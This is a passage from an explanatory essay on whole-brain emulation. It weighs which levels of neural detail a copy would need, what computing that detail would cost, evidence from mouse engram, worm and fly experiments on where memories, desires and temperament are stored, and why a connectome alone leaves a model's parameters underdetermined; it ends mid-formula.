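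Lee also argued from protein folding. Biologists knew the building blocks of proteins and much of the chemistry between them, yet they could not reliably calculate how a protein would fold. Lee doubted that computers would manage it for an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. The program AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of a great many proteins, but it learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and does not simulate how the atoms move. So Lee's forecast was too pessimistic, but his point that knowing the parts may not be enough partly holds.

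He also feared that brain simulation might be intractable in the way that the hardest folding problems are, with the work growing explosively as the problem gets bigger. This seems wrong, because a computer runs a model forward by updating each part at each time step, so twice as many neurons and synapses need about twice as much work. There may still be too many parts to simulate, but that again depends on the level of detail.

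Hanson makes his best argument in an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*. Any device that processes signals has far more physical properties than signals, and it can work only if most of those properties don't disturb the signals. He rejects comparisons between brains and weather because the weather doesn't have the function of processing signals. People can still do most of what their jobs require after a knock on the head, or on a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. Hanson infers that the brain's function doesn't depend on most of its physical details.

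Hanson wants emulations that can replace human workers, and he says that the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be good enough. He may well be right about the work. Mandelbaum uses the effects of drugs to argue that wiring alone does not fix a person's psychological state, and the two can both be right. An accountant on a stimulant may still add up a column of figures correctly, even if his temperament changes so much that his family finds him unbearable. The drug evidence shows that skills can survive a chemical disturbance, but it doesn't show that temperament or desires will.

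A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias raised another difficulty, which is that evolution doesn't always produce clean layers. When Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to produce circuits on reprogrammable chips, one circuit relied on stray electrical effects that human designers try to exclude. But a brain has to keep working through fevers, hunger and ageing while its cells constantly replace their proteins, so natural selection should have removed most designs that needed a precise arrangement of molecules.

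Jones's argument about measurement is stronger. The equations for a synapse contain numbers that differ from one synapse to the next and change over time. Without molecular information, researchers would have to measure each synapse experimentally, which they can't do in a dead brain. But needing molecular information to set these numbers doesn't mean that the emulation has to simulate the molecules.

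*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions the enzyme COMT as a case where a molecule affects thought. COMT breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and a common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory. A level 4 model has no dopamine concentration for the enzyme to change. At level 6, a modeller could represent the variant by changing one number, the rate at which dopamine disappears, without simulating any COMT molecules.

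However, there are a great many such numbers. Linssen and Koene note that researchers have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect, and warn that small effects may interact strongly. An emulation also has to keep learning. If its rules for changing synapses were slightly wrong, it might resemble the person well at first but less well a year later.

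### What the detail would cost

Linssen and Koene treat the level of detail as a trade-off between fidelity and computing resources. Modellers can merge a neuron's compartments, and the errors grow gradually as they merge more. Halving the time between updates usually makes a simulation more accurate but roughly doubles the computation. Storing each synapse in fewer bits saves a great deal of memory because there are so many synapses. Linssen and Koene expect people to choose different compromises, much as they do with food and supplements.

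Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what a human emulation would need to run in real time. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

| Level | What the computer stores | Storage | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 TB | 10¹⁸ |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 one-byte variables each | 10,000 TB | 10²² |
| 6: metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 one-byte variables each | 1,000,000 TB | 10²⁵ |

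Level 5 needs only a quarter more storage than level 4 but, according to the table, 10,000 times as much computation. The factor should probably be 1,000, because the table appears to understate the computation for level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the table gives 10¹⁸.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy the processing power for level 5. The date was 2033 if supercomputer trends continued, and 2068 if the slower trend for ordinary computers continued. A billion dollars would bring these dates forward to about 2022 and 2049. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. The dates cover only computing power, and emulation also requires the data to run on the computer.

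More recent estimates for simple models are somewhat lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, using models with one or five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and 1,300 to 2,600 TB of memory. Memory and the speed of connections between chips are now the main hardware obstacles. Just storing the model would take roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the large processors that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

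*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes how Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University, and his colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time, mainly because moving data between processors took so long. An MRI scan of Feng's brain guided the density and connections of the model's neurons. Such scans blur tens of thousands of neurons together, so the model could not contain his individual synapses. The project tested computing at human scale and did not come close to copying Feng.

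Lack of data is another reason, besides computing power, to prefer a coarser level. Schons says that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers. For 86 billion neurons this comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ numbers, and researchers often have too little data to determine them. Several incompatible sets of values may fit the same recordings. A level 6 model that consists mostly of guesses could resemble the person less than a level 5 model based mostly on measurements.

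### The least that counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must contain to count as an emulation. Their definition sets a requirement on each of seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
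| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse, possibly including other cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuron model | Unspecified | Neurons with compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or finer |

The compartments and neuromodulators put this definition at about Fiala's level 5 or beyond. A level 4 model would not qualify, even if Fiala was right that it might capture something specific to one brain. The definition also requires one update per microsecond, or a million per second, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 per second at level 5. This would raise the computation a hundredfold, to 10²⁴ operations per second. Schons, who helped to write the definition, asks only for a resolution of milliseconds or less in his own guide.

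A model could satisfy all seven requirements and still be a bad copy, for example if its neuromodulators interacted with feedback but had the wrong strengths for the person. Zanichelli and colleagues list personality separately from the seven dimensions, as one aspect of a model's output, on a scale from no traits to a complete profile.

Their definition of "whole brain" is looser, because it requires only 90% of the brain's neurons. About 68 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. A model could therefore include the entire cerebellum, omit nearly half of the other neurons and still count as a whole brain. The hypothalamus, which is important for hunger and thirst, is so small that leaving it out would barely change the total, so a neuron count is a poor guide to whether a copy would want anything.

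### One byte per synapse

Suppose a modeller decides to keep one number for each synapse, its strength. With 86 billion neurons and about 7,000 synapses on each, there are

86 × 10⁹ × 7,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

One byte can distinguish 256 strengths, so storing a strength for every synapse takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 0.6 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). The modeller would therefore reduce 3 to 5 megabytes of images per synapse to a single byte.

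The comparison is a little unfair, because a list of strengths is useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. If the file groups synapses by the neuron that receives the signal, each entry only needs to add the number of the neuron that sends it. Giving each of 86 billion neurons a unique number takes 37 bits per number, which fits in five bytes. Adding five bytes per synapse raises the total to 3.6 petabytes, and the scan is still more than 500,000 times larger.

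Much of the difference is waste, because neighbouring points in an image tend to look alike and the microscope adds noise. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that shrink such images by a factor of up to 128. Even after compression, the scan would be around 30,000 times larger than the 0.6 petabytes of strengths, so most of what remains is detail the modeller has chosen to ignore.

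Some of the ignored detail could matter. The images show where on a neuron each synapse sits, how large it is, how thick the branches are and which other cells lie nearby. Rounding a synapse's strength to one of 256 values is probably harmless, because the errors go in both directions. Ignoring its position may do more harm, because signals from distant branches often weaken on their way to the cell body, and a model that left this out would make distant synapses too strong. If the modeller kept the images, somebody could add the positions later.

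After destroying the tissue, technicians could not go back for the receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators that the electron microscope had missed. To include these molecules, they would have to label them or use another imaging method beforehand. They would need to decide which molecules to look for before anyone knew which ones an emulation needed.

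## Recovering beliefs, desires and temperament from a preserved brain

Before technicians cut up a preserved brain, they need to know which of its features carry the person's beliefs, desires and temperament. There is good experimental evidence about which features carry long-term memory, and therefore most beliefs, nearly all of it from mice. Desires and temperament are harder to study, and some of the best evidence about them comes from flies.

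### Switching a memory on

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that stores a memory an engram. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) gives three criteria for showing that particular neurons hold an engram: the neurons should change as the animal learns, blocking them should interfere with the memory, and activating them artificially should bring the memory back. Researchers had already met the first two criteria. When they destroyed or silenced a small set of neurons in a mouse's amygdala, a region important for fear, the mouse had trouble recalling a particular fear.

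Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used light to reactivate a fear memory in genetically altered mice. A gene called *c-fos* switches on in neurons that have just been active. In these mice it also triggered production of a light-sensitive protein, so neurons that were active at a chosen time would later fire when blue light reached them. The antibiotic doxycycline blocked production of the protein, so the researchers could control when neurons were tagged by adding it to the mice's food or leaving it out. They tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs for remembering places and events.

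Twelve mice spent five days getting used to box A, where they hardly ever froze (a sign of fear), with or without the light. The researchers then took them off the antibiotic for two days and gave them electric shocks in a different box, B. This tagged the neurons that were active while the mice learned to fear box B. Back on the antibiotic and back in box A, the mice froze for about 15% of the time while the light was on, significantly more than when it was off. A mouse that returns to the box where it received shocks typically freezes for about 60% of the time. Freezing in box A rose to 25% of the time in mice that went without the antibiotic for only one day, which tagged fewer irrelevant neurons, and to 35% when the researchers stimulated both sides of the brain.

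The light itself did not frighten the mice. It had no effect on 12 mice that went through the same procedure without shocks, or on 12 that received shocks but whose tagged neurons made only a fluorescent protein. It also had no effect on five mice whose neurons were tagged during a visit to a harmless box, C, before they received shocks in B. The sets of neurons activated in B and C overlapped no more than chance would predict.

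The team also gave mice a false memory. Ramirez explains in *Implanting false memories* that they tagged the neurons active while the mice were in a harmless box, then stimulated those neurons while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice then froze in the harmless box. The 2026 review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that this worked with neurons in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. On the dispositional account of belief, the mice had acquired at least part of a false belief about the box.

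Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, created a memory in mice without any real experience. In ordinary training, a mouse smells an odour, gets a shock and later avoids the odour. The researchers replaced the odour with light on one glomerulus, a cluster of nerve endings that responds to particular smells. They replaced the shock with light on one of two pathways into the ventral tegmental area, a deep brain region that produces dopamine. Stimulating one pathway made the mice averse to the odour, and stimulating the other made them attracted to it. The artificial memories used circuits that overlapped with those of real ones, and both kinds needed activity in the amygdala to affect behaviour.

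Two mice could receive the same artificial smell and end up with opposite attitudes to it, and the difference remained after the light went off. A learned desire therefore seems to leave a lasting trace in the brain, much as a learned fact does, and a scan that captured one might well capture the other.

None of these experiments shows that a scan would find the trace. The tag depends on genes that researchers put into the mouse before it learned anything, and a dead person's neurons carry no such tag. An emulation wouldn't need one, because a model that copied every relevant feature of every neuron would contain the engrams even if no one could identify them. The bigger difficulty is that the experiments show which cells are involved but not what has physically changed. The light makes the tagged neurons fire directly, but this frightens only mice that have received shocks, so something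 must have changed between those neurons and the mouse's muscles. The synapses may have become stronger, or some neurons may fire more readily.

The experiments suggest that a model has to get individual neurons right. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, published in 2026, experimenters tagged neurons that were active at different moments of fear training. Reactivating neurons tagged during the shock, or while the mouse was freezing, made mice freeze a day later. Reactivating neurons tagged just before the shock, or while the mouse was not freezing, had no effect, although the experimenters had tagged about as many of them. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* reports that timing matters too. Twenty pulses of light a second could bring back a memory through the dentate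 gyrus, but four a second worked better in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex. An emulation could therefore have the right neurons in the right regions and still fail to recall something because they fired at the wrong rate.

Some memories also remain in the brain after the animal can no longer recall them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists an experiment in which stimulating the dentate gyrus of adult mice brought back memories they had formed in infancy and forgotten. A copy of a person would presumably inherit such memories, and a faithful copy should be as unable to recall them as the person was.

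There is much less evidence of this kind from humans. Ramirez and colleagues mention the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated parts of the temporal lobe during epilepsy operations. Eight percent of his patients reported vividly recalling an episode, but it is hard to know how many of those episodes had really happened.

### What survives deep cooling

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest stops the brain's electrical activity, but patients keep their long-term memories, so these memories can't be stored in ongoing electrical activity. They don't seem to need a steady supply of new proteins either. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that blocking protein production during training or shortly afterwards disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later does not affect recall.

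The operation is weaker evidence about what a scan has to show. A patient wakes up with the same synapses as before and with nearly the same ion channels, receptors and other proteins in the same places. Any of these could have held the memories while the brain was cold. An electron microscope shows the synapses but misses most of the proteins.

Cooling can also alter synapses. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on a neuron's branches. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that mature hippocampal neurons lose spines in the cold and regrow them in the same places when rewarmed. Something other than the spine must therefore mark the place, at least for a while. A brain that got very cold before its tissue was fixed might appear to have lost synapses that it would have regrown, so it seems safer to apply the fixative before cooling.

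*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which *C. elegans* worms learned a behaviour, spent time in cryogenic storage and still showed the behaviour after revival. One of the paper's authors did the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. Like the surgery, the experiment shows that memory can survive a complete stop while every kind of molecule is left in place.

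### Memories outside the synapses

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list several features besides synapses that might store memories. A neuron can change its ion channels so that it fires more or less easily, which neuroscientists call intrinsic plasticity. It can also make lasting chemical changes to its proteins or to the packaging of its DNA. Experience also changes the fatty insulation around axons and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Several of these mechanisms might work together or store the same information.

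Intrinsic plasticity is a problem for scanning. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts, and a certain smell raises it by only 12. The smell would make the neuron fire if the synapses that carry it became a quarter stronger, or if changes in the neuron's ion channels lowered the threshold to 12 millivolts. Stronger synapses tend to be larger, so an electron microscope could probably show the first change, but it would not show the second. The model's neuron would then fail to fire when the real one would.

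However, the two changes would not store the same information. A neuron with a lower threshold responds more readily to all its inputs, so the threshold alone can't record which smell was important. A human brain also has only 86 billion thresholds, assuming one per neuron, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. Excitability can vary between the branches of one neuron, which narrows the gap somewhat. Even so, it seems more likely that synapses hold most of the detail and that excitability affects which memories come to mind. A copy with the right synapses but the wrong thresholds might know everything the person knew but often recall the wrong memories.

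A more radical view is that memories are stored in molecules inside the cell, and synapses mainly provide access to them. Experiments that interfered with a memory by erasing particular synapses are evidence against this, but not decisive, because losing access to a memory would look much like losing the memory. A milder view is that synapses hold the memory, but their strength depends on molecular details that the microscope can't show, such as the number and type of receptors. This view is close to orthodox neuroscience, and it would make a purely anatomical scan incomplete.

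Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the study of memory with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent unit for memory.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals. They often drift and act on any neuron within range that has the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects it to the neuron that released them. They help control feeding, sleep, arousal, reproduction and learning, so they are important for desires and temperament as well as memory.

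Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped neuropeptide signals in the worm, whose 302 neurons and roughly 2,300 synaptic connections biologists already knew. They inferred the signals from laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, and from measurements of gene activity that showed which neurons make each peptide and receptor. They drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and both have fibres in the same bundle.

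In the worm *C. elegans*, peptides could connect 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, whereas synapses connect 2.5%. If peptides can also travel between bundles in the same part of the body, as some seem to, the figure rises to 44%. Only about 5% of the pairs in the 34% also share a synapse, so a synaptic map alone would omit nearly all of these links. The worm's CAN neurons have no chemical synapses and would look isolated on such a map, yet they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had already indicated that signalling by dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals also happens mainly outside the synaptic wiring.

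These are possible routes for signals, not observed ones. A neuron may make a peptide but rarely release it, or release it with little effect. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues may also have missed some routes, because they used a strict cut-off for gene activity.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He points out that nobody has simulated the worm's, despite having the complete diagram. That could also be because modellers haven't yet found the right method, but the peptide map identifies something the diagram leaves out. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole worm as it behaves.

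Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues made their map by combining the worm's anatomy with data about each type of neuron, so they did not need to measure every peptide in any one animal. Modellers might do the same for a human brain if they could tell each neuron's type from a scan. This would be an enormous job, since most neurons in the mouse cortex appear to make several peptides and several peptide receptors, and human neurons are presumably similar. It would also recover only what is typical of humans, so it would not show whether one person made twice as much of some peptide as another.

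### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

Some desires depend on set points, which are levels that the body tends to return to. The hypothalamus, for example, helps to keep the concentration of salt in the blood within narrow limits, partly by making a person thirsty. A crude model of thirst is

thirst = *k*(*c* − *s*), whenever *c* is greater than *s*,

where *c* is the concentration of salt in the blood, *s* is the set point and *k* is the sensitivity. In an emulation, the body simulator would supply *c*, but *k* and *s* depend on the person's brain. If the modellers set *s* too low, the emulation would be thirsty when its simulated blood was perfectly normal. If they made *k* too small, it could know that it needed water and hardly want any.

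An electron microscope can show the neurons that detect salt and the neurons they connect to, but not how sensitive their ion channels are, so *k* and *s* remain largely unknown. This may not matter much for thirst, because healthy people have similar set points and a modeller could use a typical one. It matters more for desires that vary widely between people, such as the desire for company, sex or risk. If the modeller used typical values for these, the emulation's desires would differ from those of the person who died.

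Dopamine raises a similar problem. Its effect on a neuron depends on how much dopamine reaches the neuron, how many receptors the neuron has and how strongly each receptor acts. In the simplest model these three quantities multiply, so if the modellers overestimate each by 20%, the combined effect is 1.2³, or about 1.73 times what it should be. If they underestimate each by 20%, it is 0.8³, or about half. An emulation could therefore be much more or much less keen on rewards than the original person, even though no single estimate was off by more than 20%. A living brain can partly compensate by adjusting its receptors, but an emulation could do so only if the modellers had included that mechanism.

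Some desires are easier to recover. A man's desire to see his daughter again depends on his memories of her and on what he has learned to value, and experiments by Vetere and colleagues suggest that learned attitudes leave lasting traces. It might be easier to tell from a scan whom he loved than how strongly he loved them.

### Flies with habits of their own

Flies, like people, have lasting individual habits. Researchers can test a fly's habits and then examine its brain, but nobody can map the synapses of a person whose temperament they have studied for years.

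*A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) cites several cases in which small differences in wiring predict a fly's behaviour. In one, flies walked back and forth between two black stripes that they could see but not reach. Some walked nearly straight and others wandered. Each fly behaved much the same way when researchers retested it days later, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 between tests. The habit did not seem to be genetic, because inbreeding did not make the flies more alike and the offspring of the straightest walkers walked no straighter than the offspring of the worst wanderers.

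The researchers traced differences in how straight flies walk to a group of visual neurons that send fibres across to the other side of the brain. Chance events during development leave some flies with more of these fibres on one side than the other. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between lopsidedness and wandering was −0.67, so the wiring accounted for about 45% of the variation. Silencing the neurons reduced the correlation to almost zero. Depriving flies of sight in one eye, which made their vision lopsided, also made them walk straighter. This is good evidence that wiring can cause a lasting individual trait, and the fibres are large enough to appear in any decent connectome.

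Churgin and colleagues studied something closer to a desire: which of two unpleasant smells individual flies preferred. The flies differed in their preferences despite being nearly identical genetically. In 69 flies, the researchers then recorded activity in the neurons that carry smell information deeper into the brain. One pattern in the recordings accounted for about 20% of the variation in preference. They estimate that the figure would be 46% without measurement error or changes over time, but the 90% interval is 6% to 90%.

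They also looked for a physical cause by measuring, in 53 other flies, the density of Bruchpilot, a protein found at the sites where neurons release transmitters. It accounted for about 9% of the variation in preference (p = 0.031). In the 31 flies they had set aside to check the result, it accounted for 8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Electron microscopes can show the structures that Bruchpilot helps to form, so a connectome might capture this difference. But the effect is small and uncertain, and recordings from living flies predicted their preferences better than this one structural measurement did.

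Neuromodulators also affect how much flies differ from one another. Each fly has some bias towards turning left or right in a maze. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* reports that these biases varied more among flies reared with spiders than among others (0.11 compared with 0.08 on a measure of spread, p = 0.006). A drug that reduces serotonin production brought the spread down to 0.10 (p = 0.021). Neither the spiders nor the drug shifted the average bias to the left or right. So serotonin may influence how much individual flies differ, but we could not predict which way a fly turns from its serotonin level. Predicting that would probably require looking at its wiring.

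The two kinds of evidence are reasonably consistent. Some lasting differences between individuals are in the wiring, so Mandelbaum's worry that a wiring map would leave out temperament altogether seems too strong. But walking between stripes is very different from kindness, and even in flies more than half the variation remained unexplained.

### What 312 neuroscientists expected

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how much a preserved brain would retain. They emailed two groups and received answers from 33 people who had published on engrams and related work (12% of those invited) and 279 who had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference (7%). The invitation mentioned memory but not brain emulation, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts who took part.

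Although 70.5% of survey respondents agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on connections and synaptic strengths, far fewer thought that anyone could read a memory from them. Only 45.6% agreed that a specific memory, such as a password, could in theory be extracted from a perfect static record of the brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. As for what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose recordings of the brain's changing activity (46.5%). A majority also thought that extracting a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Many of the people who think memory is structural would therefore not consider electron microscopy sufficient on its own.

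The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers varied widely, with some evidence of two clusters around 10% and 75%, so the median may reflect disagreement as much as shared doubt. Engram specialists were more pessimistic (median 30%, compared with 50% for the others), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

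Respondents then estimated the probability that an emulation could accurately reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if modellers had the preserved brain and recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal while it was alive. The increase suggests that many neuroscientists expect activity in the living brain to reveal something about an individual that structure does not, or at least that nobody could work out from structure. The median respondent expected the first mouse emulation around 2065 and the first human emulation around 2125.

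These figures are rough guesses, and some respondents described their own answers as speculation. The median probabilities for emulating a brain and decoding a single memory were almost identical, even though an emulation should require much more information. The questions were about memory, so a respondent who gave 40% may have had a different opinion on whether a copy would keep a person's sense of humour.

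### What preservation keeps and loses

The survey's questions were about brains preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Technicians pump an aldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels, where it links proteins together and stops them from moving or decaying. They then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes glassy, without forming ice crystals that would tear the tissue. No known method can revive a brain after fixation, but emulation doesn't require revival, and the cold preserves the brain until somebody has a better way to scan it.

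Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that the method preserves the connectome and the shapes and positions of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also expect it to keep proteins, fats, carbohydrates, DNA and RNA roughly where they were. If so, most candidates for storing long-term memory, including receptors and ion channels, would still be there. Some studies have found that aldehydes distort fine structure compared with very rapid freezing, while others have found little difference.

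A preserved brain loses the differences in electrical charge and ion concentration across its cell membranes, along with its activity and probably its short-term memories. Losing these differences is probably not serious in itself, because modellers could restore ordinary values.

Damage before fixation is the larger problem. When a person dies in the ordinary way, blood stops flowing, tissue begins to decompose, and cells and synapses may be lost before anyone can intervene. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked people to imagine a perfect procedure on a laboratory animal, so the 40% estimate applies to a brain in better condition than most people's would be. Even for a perfectly preserved brain, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* calls it unresolved whether structure alone would be enough to keep memory, let alone personal identity.

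Preserved molecules must also be made visible, and Zanichelli and colleagues favour expansion microscopy for this. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel and make it swell until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish individual synapses. Fluorescent labels can then mark chosen proteins. This could show which receptors sit at a synapse or which peptides a neuron makes, but it would not directly show how strongly a receptor acts or how much dopamine a neuron typically released. Modellers would have to estimate these from the molecules they could see, and they would need experiments on living tissue to learn how.

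The table shows where each property is most likely located and what each type of scan could reveal. The rows on desires and temperament are based more on inference from animals than on measurements in people.

| Property | Likely carrier | Visible in electron microscopy | Visible with molecular labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something heard a moment ago | Current firing and other short-lived states | No | No |
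| Long-term memories and most beliefs | Connections and synaptic strengths, perhaps with help from molecules inside cells | Connections yes; strengths partly, from the size of synapses | Better, because labels can show receptors |
| Which memories come to mind easily | Synaptic strengths and the excitability of neurons | Partly | Better, if labels show the relevant ion channels |
| Learned likes and dislikes | Synapses, including those that link memories to reward and fear | Partly | Better, though the strength of a desire remains uncertain |
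| Hunger and thirst | Circuits in the hypothalamus, their set points, and signals from the body | Circuits only | Receptors and channels, but not the body's signals or the set points directly |
| Temperament | Wiring, receptor densities, neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Wiring only | Many of the molecules, but not how strongly they act |

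## Turning a scan into a running model: evidence from worms, flies and mice

To turn a scan into a running model, modellers still have to work out how strongly each synapse acts and when each neuron fires. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a connectome as a large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. An entry may also have a plus or minus sign to show whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The table leaves out the strength of a single synapse, the delay before it acts and the electrical properties of the neurons.

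Modellers fill these gaps in three main ways. They can give every neuron the same standard values and run the connectome as it is. They can keep the connectome fixed and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain. Or they can largely do without a connectome and train a model directly on recordings of activity and behaviour.

Standard values need the least data but ignore most differences between neurons. Fitting works best with a connectome and recordings from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues say such pairs are exceptionally rare. Training on recordings needs no scan, but the model can learn only what the recordings contain.

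### Why wiring does not settle behaviour

Some of the best evidence on this comes from a small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters that drives some of the stomach muscles in a regular pattern, the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. Versions with very different values produced virtually indistinguishable activity, so one could not work out the values from the rhythm alone.

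Later models gave similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that all produced the rhythm with the same order of events, even though seven of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed.

Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters of the crustacean circuit also differ between real animals, by a factor of two to six. Crabs all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and the differences between them become visible only under extreme conditions, when the rhythm breaks down.

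Two models can produce the same output until conditions change. Suppose each active synapse in model A raises a neuron's voltage by 1 millivolt, and the neuron fires at 8 millivolts. In model B, each synapse adds 1.5 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 12. Both neurons need eight active synapses to fire, so a record of their firing can't distinguish the models. Now a neuromodulator raises both voltages by 3 millivolts. Neuron A then needs only five active synapses, while neuron B needs six. A modeller who fitted the wrong model to recordings of a calm animal would discover the error only when the animal became excited.

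The title of a 2025 study of a modified Prinz model states its finding: *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. Intrinsic conductances determine the currents that flow through a neuron's own ion channels. If the same is true of other circuits, that is a problem for scanning, because an electron microscope gives some idea of a synapse's strength but doesn't show the ion channels. A three-cell rhythm generator is much simpler than a human cortex, though, and memory may depend on exact synaptic strengths more than a rhythm does.

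Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for a real brain. The "student" has the same connections but different values for its neurons and synapses, and they trained it to reproduce what the teacher does. They found that the connections and the task were often not enough to determine the student's activity, because it could do the same task in a different way.

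Recording some of the neurons may solve this. According to the summary of a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) on this work, recordings from a small subset can remove the ambiguity, so that the student's activity matches the teacher's even in unrecorded neurons. The theory can also show which neurons would be most useful to record. Presumably a small subset can be enough because the activity of many neurons rises and falls together.

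This is encouraging, but a "small" share of the neurons in a human brain may still be a large number. One in a thousand would be 86 million. Zanichelli and colleagues put the record for mouse cortex at about one million, using calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent sensor shows roughly when neurons are active. The teacher and student also follow the same kind of equations, whereas a modeller doesn't know the right equations for a brain. And the person has to be alive for the recording, so the method can't help somebody whose brain is already in storage.

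### Worms

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has 302 neurons and biologists have long known its wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on this connectome and attached to a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. But an eLife reviewer of the 2026 paper *The digital sphinx* described previous attempts to model the worm's nervous system and behaviour as largely unsatisfying. Both can be true, because a model can reproduce crawling convincingly without reproducing most of what a worm does.

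The same reviewer pointed out that the worm connectome used in the paper doesn't show which connections excite and which inhibit. If each of the 302 neurons could be either excitatory or inhibitory, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Knowing each neuron's transmitter rules out many of these, but not all, because the same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another. Peptides also carry signals outside the wiring, which adds further unknowns.

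Researchers have proposed measuring the missing properties directly, by using light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how all the others respond. With 302 neurons, they would have to test 302 × 301, or 90,902, ordered pairs, which is a lot of work but possible. The human brain has about 7 × 10²¹ such pairs, too many to test. Experiments on the worm could still show which properties an emulation needs and whether modellers can infer them from a better scan.

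### Two models of the fly brain

The best-known model with standard values is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in Nature in 2024, using a connectome with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave all of them the same threshold, time constant and other properties. The strength of each connection came from a simple formula:

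*w* = *k* × *s* × *n*

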